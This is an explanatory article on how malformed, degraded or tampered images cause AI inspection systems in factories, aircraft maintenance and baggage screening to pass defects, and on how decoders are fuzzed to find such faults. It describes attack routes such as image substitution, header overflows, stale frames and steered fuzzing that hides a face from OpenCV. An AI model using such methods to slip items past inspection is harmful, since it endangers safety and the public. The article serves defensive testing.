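# Malicious and malformed image inputs to AI inspection systems, and how such inputs are tested

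## What is an AI inspection system, and where do images enter it?

An AI inspection system takes pictures of objects and uses them to decide whether each object may move on, such as to the next stage of assembly, back into service on an aircraft, or through to the departure gate. A camera or scanner makes the picture, and software sends it to a computer and prepares it for the AI model. The model turns the picture into a number or a set of marked regions, and a decision rule uses that output to pass the item, reject it, or hold it for a person to check.

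An inspection system can make two kinds of error. It can pass a defective or forbidden item, which is called an *escape*, or reject a good one, which is called a *false reject*. A weak model makes many errors of both kinds even on good images, but the image can also be the cause. It may violate the rules of its file format or assumptions built into the software, or someone may have altered the image or the object being imaged to get the wrong verdict.

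### What the systems inspect

*Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual factory arrangement. Goods such as circuit boards, pharmaceutical tablets or 3D-printed metal parts travel along a conveyor under a camera. The images go to a decision station that looks for defects, and the results go on to a quality control centre. There is little time for inspection. On a circuit-board line, for example, a component can pass the camera and reach its place on the board in under ten seconds.

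Aircraft need inspection inside and out. For exterior inspection, Merola, Guida and Marulo, in *Computer Vision Algorithms for the Identification of Damages on Full-Scale Aircraft Components*, trained a detector on photographs of two fuselage sections, with drone inspection in mind. Its accuracy was 75% on missing rivets, 63% on corroded ones and 87% on general damage. To see inside an engine, inspectors use a borescope, a small camera on the end of a long probe. RTX (2026), Pratt & Whitney's parent company, reports in a press release that the engine maker has applied AI-assisted borescope software to its V2500 engine and completed pilots on two others. The release gives no error rates. GE Aerospace and Waygate Technologies have added on-screen templates that guide the inspector to the same recommended views of the turbine blades each time, according to AviationPros' *GE Aerospace and Waygate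 Technologies Debut New Automated Solution for Engine Inspections* (2026).

Inspectors use X-rays, ultrasound or heat to look for damage below the surface. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes an inspection using heat in its concept paper on machine learning, which offers a first set of objectives and is not yet definitive guidance. An inspector warms a composite panel and photographs it with an infrared camera in a cooler room. Water in the core, or a layer that has separated, stores and conducts heat differently from undamaged material and appears as a patch in the image. The software highlights the patch and gives the type and severity of the damage. The inspector then decides whether the structure is free of defects, has only damage within the allowable limits, or needs a deeper inspection or a repair. EASA classes this as Level 1B, meaning that the AI supports a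 human decision, and the inspector signs off the result. EASA warns that an inspector who trusts the software may check less thoroughly where it has marked nothing. Many of these inspections are meant to catch damage before it grows to a critical size, so a miss can affect safety.

Baggage screening is further along. Frankfurt Airport runs AI detection of prohibited items on more than 50 CT scanners, with staff making the final decision (Passenger Terminal Today, *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*). In July 2026, Italy's aviation authority certified software that allows "alarm-only" review, in which operators look only at images the software has flagged (Passenger Terminal Today, *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX*). Maastricht Aachen Airport's new hold-baggage system can handle more than 1,800 bags an hour, or one every two seconds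 (Passenger Terminal Today, *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes first in the world to operate AI-driven CT*, 2026).

How much harm a fooled model can do depends on how much of the inspection people still do. If an inspector examines and signs off every image, they can still catch the model's error, though an overconfident inspector may not. Under alarm-only review, nobody looks at the image of a bag the software passed, so an item the model misses gets through the checkpoint unless another check catches it.

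### From lens to verdict

*Quality inspection of critical aircraft engine components* (Cannizzaro, Simone and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype inspection station built in an industrial plant for honeycomb parts of aircraft engines. These parts consist of small hexagonal cells on a metal support. Heat during production can leave cells damaged, open or badly bonded.

A robot arm carries the camera over the part, and an industrial controller triggers the shot. The camera's sensor has 61 million pixels and turns the light at each one into a whole number. The bit depth sets the range of that number, which is 0 to 255 at 8 bits and 0 to 4,095 at 12 bits.

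In a typical station, the numbers then travel over a cable or network to a computer, where software collects them in memory until it has a complete frame. If memory still holds the image of the previous part, the system can judge the wrong part even when every later step works correctly.

If an image arrives as a compressed file, a decoder unpacks it. The decoder reads the width, height, bit depth and number of colour channels from the file's header and uses them to arrange the pixels in a grid. If the header doesn't match the contents, the decoder can crash or leave junk in part of the grid. Raw camera frames need no unpacking, but the software still needs their layout to read them.

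Software then prepares the image for the model. The honeycomb station's lens captures nine slightly different views in one frame, which software separates, aligns and compares to work out the depth of each cell. Many systems also shrink the picture because the model takes a fixed input size. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) ran most of their comparison of inspection models at 256 by 256 pixels. A 61-megapixel frame reduced to that size keeps about one pixel in 930. On the polished steel sleeves that Ashraf (2026) studied in *Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line*, a typical dent or scratch covers about 0.08% of the picture. At 256 by 256, that is about 52 pixels, or a square about seven pixels wide, and anything much smaller may vanish before the model runs. Some developers also crop to the centre, but Baitieva and colleagues turned cropping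 off because it relies on defects never occurring near the edge.

Software then normalises the picture by rescaling its pixel values to the range the model had in training. OpenCV, a software library that the honeycomb team used, loads colour files with the blue channel first, while many models require red first. If nobody swaps the channels, the system doesn't crash, and the model returns a verdict as usual on a picture with the wrong colours. These requirements (size, bit depth, channel order, value range and freshness) form the system's *input contract*.

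The model runs only at this point. In the honeycomb station, a neural network outlines every cell with help from older edge-finding methods. A second module measures the outlines, applies rules for each kind of defect and colours the bad cells by severity, with red for a distortion of 30% or more. This takes about 15 seconds on a basic processor. If the station finds several defects, it rejects the part. Otherwise the robot runs a second test, pushing glass fibres into the cells and checking for light leaking into neighbouring cells.

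Images also enter through training, long before the part arrives. Engineers train the model on earlier images, and anything wrong with those images carries over into the model. In EASA's use case, the maintenance organisation calibrates the model on a data set that the aircraft manufacturer defines, then has to show that the model classifies every standard sample correctly. RTX says the Pratt & Whitney software adapts to inspectors' feedback over time, so its results can keep changing as it is used in service.

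### Two kinds of model

A *supervised defect detector* learns from pictures on which people have marked the defects. Merola and colleagues drew about 6,000 boxes around damage on 964 photographs to train theirs. An *anomaly detector* learns mostly or only from pictures of good items. It gives each new picture an *anomaly score*, which measures how much the picture differs from those of good items.

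Factories tend to prefer anomaly detectors because a well-run line produces few defective parts and, as Ashraf notes, those few often look nothing like each other. PatchCore, a widely used anomaly detector, stores numerical summaries of small patches from pictures of good parts and compares the patches of a new picture with them. A patch with no close match gets a high anomaly score. Baitieva and colleagues prefer to call such models "one-class". They reject the common label "unsupervised" as misleading because somebody first has to make sure that the training pictures show only good parts.

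Supervised detectors and anomaly detectors fail differently. A supervised detector can miss a type of damage that was absent from its training images, and there may be many such types. Baitieva and colleagues count four or five defect types in most recent data sets, but more than twenty in one from real production. An anomaly detector doesn't rely on a list of known defects, but it can mistake a harmless change, such as a new pattern of glare, for damage. It also has difficulty detecting a missing component, because the only sign of the fault is the absence of something ordinary.

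The honeycomb station is a hybrid that uses a neural network to outline cells and hand-written rules to evaluate the outlines. The network learned from pictures that people had marked up.

### Scores, thresholds and what the averages hide

The system rejects an item if its score is above a set *threshold* and passes it otherwise. Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective. The system finds 95% of the defective parts, so 5 pass inspection. It also wrongly rejects 2% of the 9,900 good parts, or 198. The reject bin then holds 293 parts, about two-thirds of which are good.

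The system in this example is 98% accurate, but a system that passed every part without inspecting it would be 99% accurate. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless when defects are rare, and false rejects and missed defects need to be counted separately. Raising the threshold rejects fewer good parts but passes more defective ones, and lowering it does the reverse. The best threshold depends on the cost of each error, and in production a missed defect usually costs much more than a rejected good part.

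Researchers mostly report *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defective item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. On MVTec AD, a popular data set with laboratory-made defects, researchers now compete to build models that score above 0.999.

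Those values do not carry over to the factory. On VAD, a data set with real production defects, PatchCore had the highest AUROC of the eight models in Baitieva and colleagues' main comparison, at 0.88. The researchers also measured something closer to a plant manager's concern, the share of good parts a system passes if it may miss only 2% of the bad ones. PatchCore passed 16.5%. On the imaginary line above, it would reject about 8,270 good parts and let 2 bad ones through. MSFlow had a lower AUROC, 0.84, but passed 26.6% of the good parts at the same setting, so a buyer who ranked the two by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that job.

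An attacker can also ignore the averages. To produce an escape, the attacker only has to lower one part's score below the threshold, which requires only a small change if the score started just above it.

### Three ways for a picture to be bad

A *malformed image* breaks its format's specification or the system's input requirements. The error may be obvious, as when half the file is missing, or invisible. EASA uses the term *inlier* for the invisible kind, a wrong value that still falls inside the permitted range, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit where the record should use Celsius. A thermal camera with the wrong unit setting could produce a whole image of inliers, which a simple range check would accept.

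A *naturally degraded image* satisfies the contract but shows the right object poorly. Ashraf's steel sleeves reflect so much light that two photographs of the same part can have very different highlights. Drone propellers shake the camera, so Merola and colleagues deliberately included blurred pictures in their training set; according to their table, 467 of the 964 are blurred.

An *adversarial image* is one that someone has altered to make the model give a wrong output. EASA classes this as an "evasion" attack, in which small changes to the input produce large changes in the output, and compares it to an optical illusion made for the model. Its example is an image projected onto a runway, which causes a landing aid to report an object there. That attack reaches the model through the camera, without anyone altering a file.

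These categories overlap. An attacker may malform a file deliberately, and a sharp, valid picture can still break the contract if it shows a different part from the one under inspection. The distinction is still useful for testing, because checking file headers does not stop an attack that uses a projector, and a model hardened against glare may still receive a frame from a minute earlier.

### Who would want to fool one

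A *threat model* states who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. Several threat models are plausible for inspection systems.

A supplier with a bad batch wants escapes, meaning defective parts that pass inspection. The supplier handles the part itself, probably knows the acceptance criteria, and sometimes delivers the inspection images with the goods, but seldom has access to the customer's model. An insider at the plant may have all of this as well as the model, the stored images, the threshold setting and the training data. False rejects may serve a saboteur equally well, because rejecting every part stops the line. A passenger with a forbidden item controls only the contents of one bag and their arrangement, and cannot safely practise on the real scanner. Even so, researchers have built objects meant to fool X-ray detectors within roughly those limits.

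A limited search of public sources found no reports of a deliberate image attack on a working AI inspection line. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a manufacturer that discovered an attack would have good reason not to disclose it, and a successful attack looks like an ordinary missed defect to people in the plant.

Inspections with human readers provide good evidence that suppliers have a motive to falsify images. *Radiograph duplication and falsification*, an alert from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a case from the construction of a large steam boiler with hundreds of tube welds and thousands of radiographs. An inspector noticed duplicate films, and an investigation found large-scale falsification. Workers had exposed several films of the same weld at once and added the identification numbers afterwards, so they could pass off films of one weld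 as films of others. The US pipeline regulator's records, PHMSA (1977), contain a similar finding from the trans-Alaska pipeline, where some radiographs presented as showing two or more welds were duplicates of one.

The closest case in which an AI system received the images is a tax fraud. MITRE (2023), a US research organisation that collects attacks on AI systems, cites losses of over $77 million from an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people in China began the scheme in 2018 and got into a local tax system by hijacking the camera feed. Both MITRE and AVID label the attack adversarial, but as they describe it, the fraudsters substituted one picture for another, which is closer to the boiler weld case than to a subtle change to pixels. Substitution is probably the first threat to consider when defending an inspection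 line.

The remaining threat model involves no attacker, and it has the best evidence. Cannizzaro and colleagues trained their honeycomb model on 75 laboratory pictures of six parts. They tested it on two other parts, first with 20 laboratory pictures and then with 20 from the plant. Sensitivity, the share of real defects that the model finds, fell from 70% to 61%, and the false alarm rate nearly doubled, from about 12% to 23%. These rates must refer to cells or pixels, not whole parts, because the published figures are consistent only if 2 to 3% of the units counted were defective. The study was small and tested an early prototype, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence of what a mature system can do. But moving the camera from a fixed mount in a laboratory to a robot arm in a plant was enough to make the results worse, without any tampering.

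## What happens when an image file or camera frame is malformed?

Before an inspection system can judge an image, software must convert a file or a stream of camera data into a grid of pixels. A malformed image can stop this conversion or corrupt the computer's memory. It can also produce an image of the right size with the wrong contents, which the model will score like any other.

### How decoding goes wrong

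The decoder uses the dimensions, bit depth and channel count in the header to reserve a block of memory for the picture. It then expands the compressed data and writes the pixels into the block row by row. Problems arise when the block size calculated from the header doesn't match the amount of pixel data in the rest of the file.

A false width or height can exhaust the computer's memory. Suppose a small file has a header that gives 50,000 by 50,000 pixels in three colours, with one byte per colour. The decoder needs

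50,000 × 50,000 × 3 = 7,500,000,000 bytes, or 7.5 GB.

The file can be tiny because a header needs only a few bytes for each dimension, and a decoder often reserves memory before checking whether the pixels exist. Many models use four-byte numbers, and converting the picture to that form would take 30 GB. Bob Friesenhahn, who maintains the image-processing program GraphicsMagick, reported on SourceForge (2018) that some corrupt JPEG files produced only a warning and then decoded as pictures of 65,281 by 65,496 pixels. In three colours, each picture takes 12.8 GB.

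The multiplication can also go wrong. Many programs store the result as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295 and wraps around to zero after that. A picture of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels is one pixel over the limit, so the software calculates its size as zero and accepts it. *CVE-2026-5443*, an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws republished by the security company Averlon, describes this kind of error in a decoder for DICOM, the standard format for medical scans and a close relative of the DICONDE format used in industrial radiography. The size check passes, and the decoder reads and writes outside its block of memory. *CVE-2026-5442*, also republished by Averlon, describes a related flaw in which the file stores its dimensions in a longer field than the decoder should accept, which allows enormous values.

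Writing outside the reserved block is called an *out-of-bounds write*, and a wrong channel count can cause one too. If software reserves space for a grey picture, with one value per pixel, and then writes three values per pixel, two-thirds of the data overwrites whatever the program stores next to that space. A flaw in Pillow, the usual Python imaging library, is similar. According to Checkmarx's *CVE-2026-59205*, versions before 12.3.0 could corrupt memory during a colour conversion if the output picture had a different colour mode from the one the conversion specified.

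A truncated file has a valid header but ends early, perhaps because a network transfer stopped. Many decoders finish the picture anyway. The developers of the standard JPEG library recommend that an application issue a warning and insert a dummy end-of-image marker when the data runs out. This lets decoding complete, and the missing area usually comes out flat grey. That is sensible in a web browser, where a partial photograph is better than none, but an inspection system may then pass a component when the image shows only half of it.

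Truncation is harder to spot in a *progressive* JPEG, which stores the whole picture coarsely first and then adds detail in later passes. If the file ends after the first pass, the image shows the entire part with no grey area, but it is slightly blurry and a fine scratch may be missing.

Some decoders return a picture even when the file contains no picture data. A GitHub user reported that stb_image, a small decoder popular for its simplicity, produced a picture of 720 by 1,480 pixels from a 177-byte file of this kind. The standard JPEG library rejected the same file.

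Damage in the middle of a file can spread, because the meaning of each compressed value often depends on those before it. PNG files contain checksums, which are calculated from the data and no longer match if it changes. These help to detect transmission errors early, according to W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*. They are little use against an attacker, who can recalculate them after altering the file. Not every decoder checks them, as noted in *PNG Decoders*, a chapter of an early PNG specification. JPEG has no equivalent checksum, so a damaged JPEG may decode into a picture with shifted colours or displaced blocks.

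In ordinary software, whether to reject truncated files is partly a matter of preference. GraphicsMagick treated the warning about a premature end of file as an error, and Friesenhahn was inclined to keep it that way unless truncated files were common. On an inspection line, frequent truncation would be a reason to repair the network, and the system should still hold every part whose image is incomplete.

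### Frames that decode and still break the contract

Raw camera frames, which need no decompression, and valid compressed files can both still break the input contract. No error message appears, because every value in the frame is an allowed number.

Bit depth is a common source of misread images. A 12-bit camera produces values from 0 to 4,095, but computers store numbers in whole bytes, so each value is usually stored in 16 bits, which can hold values up to 65,535. If the software assumes that the image uses the full 16-bit range, the brightest possible pixel appears at 4,095/65,535, or about 6% of full brightness, and the model receives a nearly black picture.

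Converting that picture to 8 bits makes the damage permanent, and brightening it later won't restore the lost detail. The usual method divides each value by 256, which leaves only 16 levels of grey. A scratch that is brighter than the surrounding metal by 5% of the camera's range differs from it by about 205 levels in the original, but by less than one level after the conversion.

The order of the two bytes also matters. PNG files store the more significant byte of a 16-bit value first, according to libpng's *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification, Version 1.2*, while most desktop processors store it last. If software reads the bytes in the wrong order, two neighbouring shades of grey, 2,047 and 2,048, become 65,287 (nearly white) and 8 (nearly black). A person would see at once that the picture is broken, but an automated line may have nobody checking the images.

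Swapped colour channels are easier to overlook. Swapping red and blue turns a rust-brown pixel (red 150, green 75, blue 30) blue, but it doesn't change a grey pixel, which has the same value in all three channels. Engineers who try out a new station on bare metal parts could therefore see normal results and discover the mistake only after the model misses corrosion on a later part.

A model can tolerate some of these errors if its training pictures contained the same ones. A network trained on pictures with red and blue reversed learns to recognize rust as blue. The danger comes when a new camera, a library update or a correction to the code changes the pictures used in training or in inspection, but not both.

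*Invalid numbers* can appear even when the camera sends none. Some software normalises each picture by subtracting its average brightness and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how much the pixels vary. In a completely blank frame all the pixels are the same, so the software divides zero by zero and gets NaN ("not a number"). Arithmetic on a NaN almost always gives another NaN, so the anomaly score usually becomes NaN too.

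The decision rule then compares the NaN with the threshold. Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, a NaN is not above, below or equal to any number. The rule "reject if the score is above the threshold, otherwise pass" therefore passes the part, while "pass if the score is at or below the threshold, otherwise reject" rejects it. The two rules give identical results for every ordinary score, so testing with ordinary pictures would not distinguish them.

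Many programs avoid dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant to the divisor. A blank frame then produces a valid but meaningless score, and the outcome depends on the type of model. A supervised defect detector will probably pass the part because a black rectangle shows no damage, while an anomaly detector will probably reject it because the frame looks nothing like a good part.

A partial frame can cause both types to miss a defect. If the network drops the last rows of a picture, the memory may still contain those rows from the previous part. The software then combines the top of the current part with the bottom of the previous one. Both halves look normal, and a dent in the lower half of the current part never reaches the model. A repeated frame replaces the whole picture with an earlier one.

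AI Village's *Beyond Adversarial Learning* is the abstract of a talk by researchers who had reported flaws in AI software. They looked at a set of new image and voice applications and concluded that attackers could easily change the results without adversarial images, by exploiting what the software assumed about its input. They also called bugs and missing input checks much more severe than weaknesses in the model. The abstract gives no numbers, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than that they are more severe.

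### Four consequences

A malformed image can crash or hang the system, corrupt its memory, produce wrong pixels with no error, or result in a stale or default verdict.

A crash or hang is the easiest failure to notice. If the line stops when the program does, no defective parts get through, but the factory loses production, and an attacker who wanted to stop the line has succeeded.

Memory corruption is less predictable. The program may crash, continue with damaged data or, if an attacker has prepared the image carefully, run the attacker's instructions. The last is the most serious result of a deliberate attack because it can give the attacker control of the station's computer, and with it the choice of any verdict. It requires a vulnerable version of the software and usually a skilled attacker.

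A changed camera setting is enough to produce wrong pixels without triggering an error. The system keeps producing verdicts at the normal rate, and its records show that it inspected every part.

Any of the other failures can lead to a stale or default verdict. For example, a program might set the verdict to "pass" at the start and change it only if the model finds a defect. If decoding fails and the program catches the error and continues, the verdict stays "pass". A line controller might likewise let a part continue if no answer arrives within its time limit. In these cases, a crash that should have been obvious can instead let a defective part pass inspection.

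Staleness is especially hard to see in the statistics. On the imaginary line described earlier, 100 of 10,000 parts are defective, and the system rejects 293 parts and misses 5 defective ones. If every part got the verdict meant for the part before it, the reject rate would hardly change, because the same verdicts would only shift by one part. But if the defects occur at random, about 97 of the 100 defective parts would pass.

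For inspection, silent wrong pixels and stale verdicts are therefore the worst of the four. They need no attacker, they let defective items through, and neither the operator nor the reject count reveals them. The remedy is a *safe verdict*, an outcome fixed in advance for any image that cannot be trusted, usually holding the item for a person to check. It has to apply when the decoder gives a warning, the score is not a valid number or the frame is too old, as well as when the program fails outright.

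### What researchers found in the software

Another group had already studied how flaws in OpenCV affect machine learning. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined three frameworks that developers use to build and run neural networks: TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0 and Torch7. TensorFlow had about 887,000 lines of code, Torch 590,000 and Caffe 127,000. The frameworks also relied on other people's code, with Caffe using 137 outside libraries, TensorFlow 97 Python modules and Torch 48 Lua modules. A developer who wrote a short program to classify pictures took on the flaws in both the framework and this outside code, mostly without knowing it.

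Xiao and colleagues found dozens of flaws, partly by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs). Fifteen received CVE numbers. Eleven were in OpenCV, which Caffe and their version of Torch used to open images. The other four were in the numerical library NumPy, a module that reads sound files, and two other image libraries. They listed a crash or denial of service as the likely threat from 12 of the 15.

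They described three effects, with unequal evidence:

- **Denial of service.** They made a sample TensorFlow program hang, using a specially made sound file. A loop in NumPy never finished when it received an empty list.
- **Evasion**, meaning a wrong classification. They argued that a flaw in OpenCV's reader for BMP images could let an attacker overwrite the model's answer in memory, or skip the model altogether. They did not demonstrate it.
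- **System compromise.** They made an image that gave them remote control of a computer running one of Caffe's sample programs. OpenCV had reserved room for 256 colours in a table but took the number of colours to read from the file.

The evasion argument matters most for inspection, but it is the only one without an experiment to support it. It is still quite believable given the demonstrated compromise, because an attacker who can run commands on the computer could also change the system's answer.

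Developers fixed many of the flaws. One OpenCV patch checks that the width and height are above zero and below a maximum, then limits the total number of pixels, using 64-bit arithmetic so that the multiplication doesn't overflow. Such a limit, if low enough, can stop images with dimensions like those in the 7.5 GB example.

Few new systems use Caffe or Torch7, so the work's findings about them are now mostly of historical interest, but its point about cameras still holds. Xiao and colleagues thought that an application connected directly to a camera gave an attacker much less opportunity than one that read files or took images from a network. They thought some risk remained, because someone could tamper with the sensor or send data straight to the server behind it. Most inspection stations also read files at some point, such as archived pictures, training data or images from a supplier.

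*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger count of 3,049 vulnerabilities, including 2,154 in TensorFlow and 563 in OpenCV. The researchers searched the development records of TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe up to January 2023 for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "malicious". Two of them then read and labelled the results by hand.

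The total should be treated with caution because only 443 of the 3,049 are official CVEs. The rest are fixes that the researchers judged relevant to security, and attackers may not have been able to exploit many of the flaws they fixed. TensorFlow's lead may also reflect better record-keeping, as it was the only one of the five projects with its own security advisories. The count covers all parts of the frameworks, and although Lai and colleagues mention flaws in opening images, including one in TensorFlow's handling of PNG files, they don't count decoder flaws separately.

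They sorted the vulnerabilities into seven root causes. The largest group, with 950 cases, came from poor control of resources such as memory. Among the flaws they considered specific to deep learning, 69% came from failing to check properties of a *tensor*, the grid of numbers that a model takes as input, such as its size, shape or type. Another 28% came from failing to check an algorithm's settings. Nearly all of these flaws were therefore missing checks on what one piece of software passes to the next. One example is a change to Keras that prevents division by zero during normalisation, the same kind of arithmetic error that a blank frame can trigger.

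*Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues) found a similar pattern in 683 vulnerabilities from seven libraries, including NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Memory-handling errors made up 33% and numerical errors 29%. Of the 198 numerical errors, 145 were integer overflows, in which a result is too large for the space the program gave it.

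### Decoder flaws in 2025 and 2026

Decoders still have these problems, including some that vision systems now use. OpenCV 4.10.0 and 4.11.0 could write to arbitrary places in memory when opening a specially made JPEG, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-53644* (2025). Version 4.12.0 fixed the flaw, and an assessment in the record, dated July 2025, lists no known exploitation. *CVE-2025-53644* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 ("critical") under one version of the standard scoring system and 6.6 ("medium") under the next. A factory would learn more from checking whether its station opens JPEG files with either affected version than from these scores.

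Truncation alone can also corrupt memory. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54874* (2025) describes a flaw in versions 2.5.1 to 2.5.3 of OpenJPEG, a decoder for the JPEG 2000 format. If the data is too short, the library may write out of bounds before it has prepared the picture's memory.

Moving the work to a graphics processor doesn't avoid the problem. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-23272* (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's nvJPEG library that lets a specially made JPEG trigger a read outside the library's memory, which might crash the program or expose data. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23274* (2025) describes a second flaw, which affects encoding (compressing a picture to save it). Certain picture dimensions made the library's index calculations overflow. A station that receives only raw frames could therefore still have the second flaw if it uses the library to archive them as JPEGs.

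*libpng 1.6.55* (Truta, 2026) announced a fix for a high-severity memory error in all earlier versions of libpng, the reference library for PNG. The error is in a function that reduces the number of colours in a picture. The images that trigger it are valid PNGs (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-25646*, 2026), so checking that a file follows the format's rules would not have stopped them. Software that never calls the function isn't exposed, so the danger to a typical inspection line is smaller than the list of affected versions suggests.

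Pillow had a flaw in opening Photoshop files. Earlier versions could write outside their memory when a section of a picture had a negative position, and the corrected version rejects such positions, according to release notes carried by the security mailing list Openwall (2026). GCVE's *GHSA-cfh3-3jmp-rvhc* (2026) gives a workaround for anyone unable to update, which is to restrict the formats that Pillow may open. An inspection line whose cameras deliver PNG files has no reason to accept Photoshop files, and a short list of permitted formats also protects against undiscovered flaws in the decoders it doesn't need.

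## How are image decoders and pipelines tested with malformed inputs?

Restricting the permitted formats reduces the number of decoders that need testing, but the station still depends on the rest. Developers test these mainly by fuzzing, which is how Xiao and colleagues found some of the flaws they reported. Fuzzing is good at finding images that crash a program. Operators also need to know whether a damaged image can let a defective part pass inspection, which searching only for crashes doesn't test.

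### How a fuzzer works

LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, describes a loop that needs little human attention once it is running:

1. The tester supplies *seed images*, ideally a varied set of small files, some valid and some broken.
2. The fuzzer picks one and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit or by inserting, deleting or copying some bytes.
3. It runs the decoder on the result. The compiler has added counters to the decoder that record which pieces of its code ran.
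4. If the image reached code that no earlier image had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and later mutates it further. Otherwise it usually throws the image away.
5. If the decoder crashes, takes too long or uses too much memory, the fuzzer saves the image to disk.

The fourth step makes the fuzzing *coverage-guided*, which greatly reduces the number of tries needed. Suppose a bug appears only when three particular bytes have particular values. Random guessing gets all three right about once in 16.8 million (256³) tries. If the decoder checks the bytes one after another, each correct guess reaches new code and the fuzzer keeps that input, so the search takes about 3 × 256 = 768 tries, not counting those spent on other bytes.

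Memory corruption may cause a crash only several images later, or never, so testers build the decoder with a memory checker. AddressSanitizer, the most common one, puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and stops the decoder as soon as the decoder accesses one. LLVM strongly recommends using such checkers, because without them the fuzzer can attribute a crash to the wrong image or miss the bug.

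Another checker, MemorySanitizer, reports when a program uses memory it never filled, which can happen with a truncated image. It wouldn't catch rows left over from a previous part's image, because the program had already filled that memory with the earlier image.

By default, libFuzzer reports a failure if decoding an image takes more than 2,048 MB of memory, which would catch the 7.5 GB picture described earlier. Its default time limit of 1,200 seconds is too long for a circuit-board line where a component reaches its place in under ten seconds. An image that stalls the decoder for a minute is already a serious failure there, but the fuzzer would not report it. The tester should set the time limit to what the line allows.

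### Getting past the checksum

Random mutation works poorly on image formats. As Green explains on his website, a PNG file starts with eight fixed bytes, followed by chunks that each contain a length, a type, data and a checksum. If the fuzzer changes the data but not the checksum, a strict decoder rejects the file before reaching the code the tester wanted to examine. A random four-byte checksum has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being correct.

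Testers can build a version of the decoder that ignores checksums, which LLVM suggests marking clearly as unsafe for production, or they can repair the checksums after each mutation. Debian's *post_library_png.so.c*, an example for the fuzzer AFL++, repairs them but stops when it reaches a chunk larger than about 1 MB. A large inspection image stored in a single chunk would therefore keep its broken checksum, which is one reason to start from small seeds.

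Lengths are harder to repair. If the fuzzer inserts a byte into a chunk without changing the stated length, the decoder takes the last byte of data for the first byte of the checksum, and everything after it is off by one. To test how badly this affects good fuzzers, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2025), in *FrameShift*, gave five of them a valid command for a simulated security chip, with three nested length fields that must agree with one another. After ten runs of 48 hours each, none had produced a command of a new size that passed the third check. Image formats use length fields in the same way.

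The method developed by Green and colleagues finds length fields by experiment. It raises a number in the file by some amount N and checks whether the program then runs less of its code. If so, it inserts N bytes at different places in the file. When an insertion brings back much of the lost code, the number was probably a length, and the insertion point shows which data it describes. The fuzzer can then change the length and the data together. Green and colleagues added this method to two fuzzers, which produced 14 and 8 commands of new sizes that passed the third check. Across all their test programs the gain was smaller, with about 6% more code reached on average.

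A *format-aware* fuzzer builds files from a description of the format. *FormatFuzzer* (2021) used written format specifications and found new memory errors in the video program ffmpeg. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) used language models to write the programs that generate the files. In its comparison, these generators covered more features of TIFF and JPEG files than the other fuzzers did, because some features require changes to several chunks at once.

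A format-aware mutator can also get past compression. LLVM's own tests include a small program that unpacks its input and crashes if the unpacked data starts with two particular letters. The code has a "good luck" comment about finding the bug without a mutator written for the purpose. PNG compresses its pixels in the same way, so byte-by-byte mutation can miss a bug that depends on particular pixel values.

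Being too careful about the format can leave important inputs untested. Android's *png proto fuzzer example* writes correct lengths and checksums but limits width and height to 4,096 pixels, because running out of memory would stop the fuzzing. It therefore never tests the huge false dimensions that exhaust a station's memory, or even a picture as large as the honeycomb station's ordinary 61-megapixel frames, since 4,096 by 4,096 is only 16.8 megapixels. A tester would need separate cases for both.

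### When nothing crashes

The fuzzers described so far would report nothing if an inspection system returned "pass" for a damaged image of a cracked blade, because the program would have run normally and given a permitted answer.

In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) used AFL, a fuzzer that looks for crashes, to find wrong answers. They started with a photograph in which a program using OpenCV detected a face. They then changed the program to exit quietly when the image-reading code crashed, so that AFL ignored those crashes, and to crash deliberately when face detection found no face. The crashes AFL could now find were missed faces. They called this *steered fuzzing*.

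After 10.1 million mutations, the fuzzer AFL produced an image file that OpenCV decoded incorrectly, so OpenCV found no face in it. Google Photos displayed the same file correctly, with the face visible. The method worked in all five trials. It required no knowledge of the face-detection model because the fault was in the code that turned the file into pixels.

Stevens and colleagues reported seven bugs. Three were in OpenCV, two in Malheur (a program that groups malicious software by behaviour), one in a library that Malheur uses to unpack archives, and one in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They found the scikit-learn bug by reading the code, because AFL couldn't test Python. They failed to exploit one of the Malheur bugs, a loss of numerical precision that never changed a result.

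They also tried a simple defence, opening each file with a second image library before giving it to OpenCV. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, the check let through only 7, or 0.22% (the paper misprints this as 0.0022%). But the pictures with the missed face passed the check because they were correctly formed JPEGs, so a filter that stops nearly all crashes can still fail to stop images that change a system's output.

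Three of the seven bugs received CVE numbers, and all three let an attacker crash the program or take control of it. The bugs that only produced wrong answers received none, and the software's maintainers labelled many of them "WONTFIX". A factory that subscribes to security alerts may therefore never hear about the kind of bug most likely to let a defective part pass inspection.

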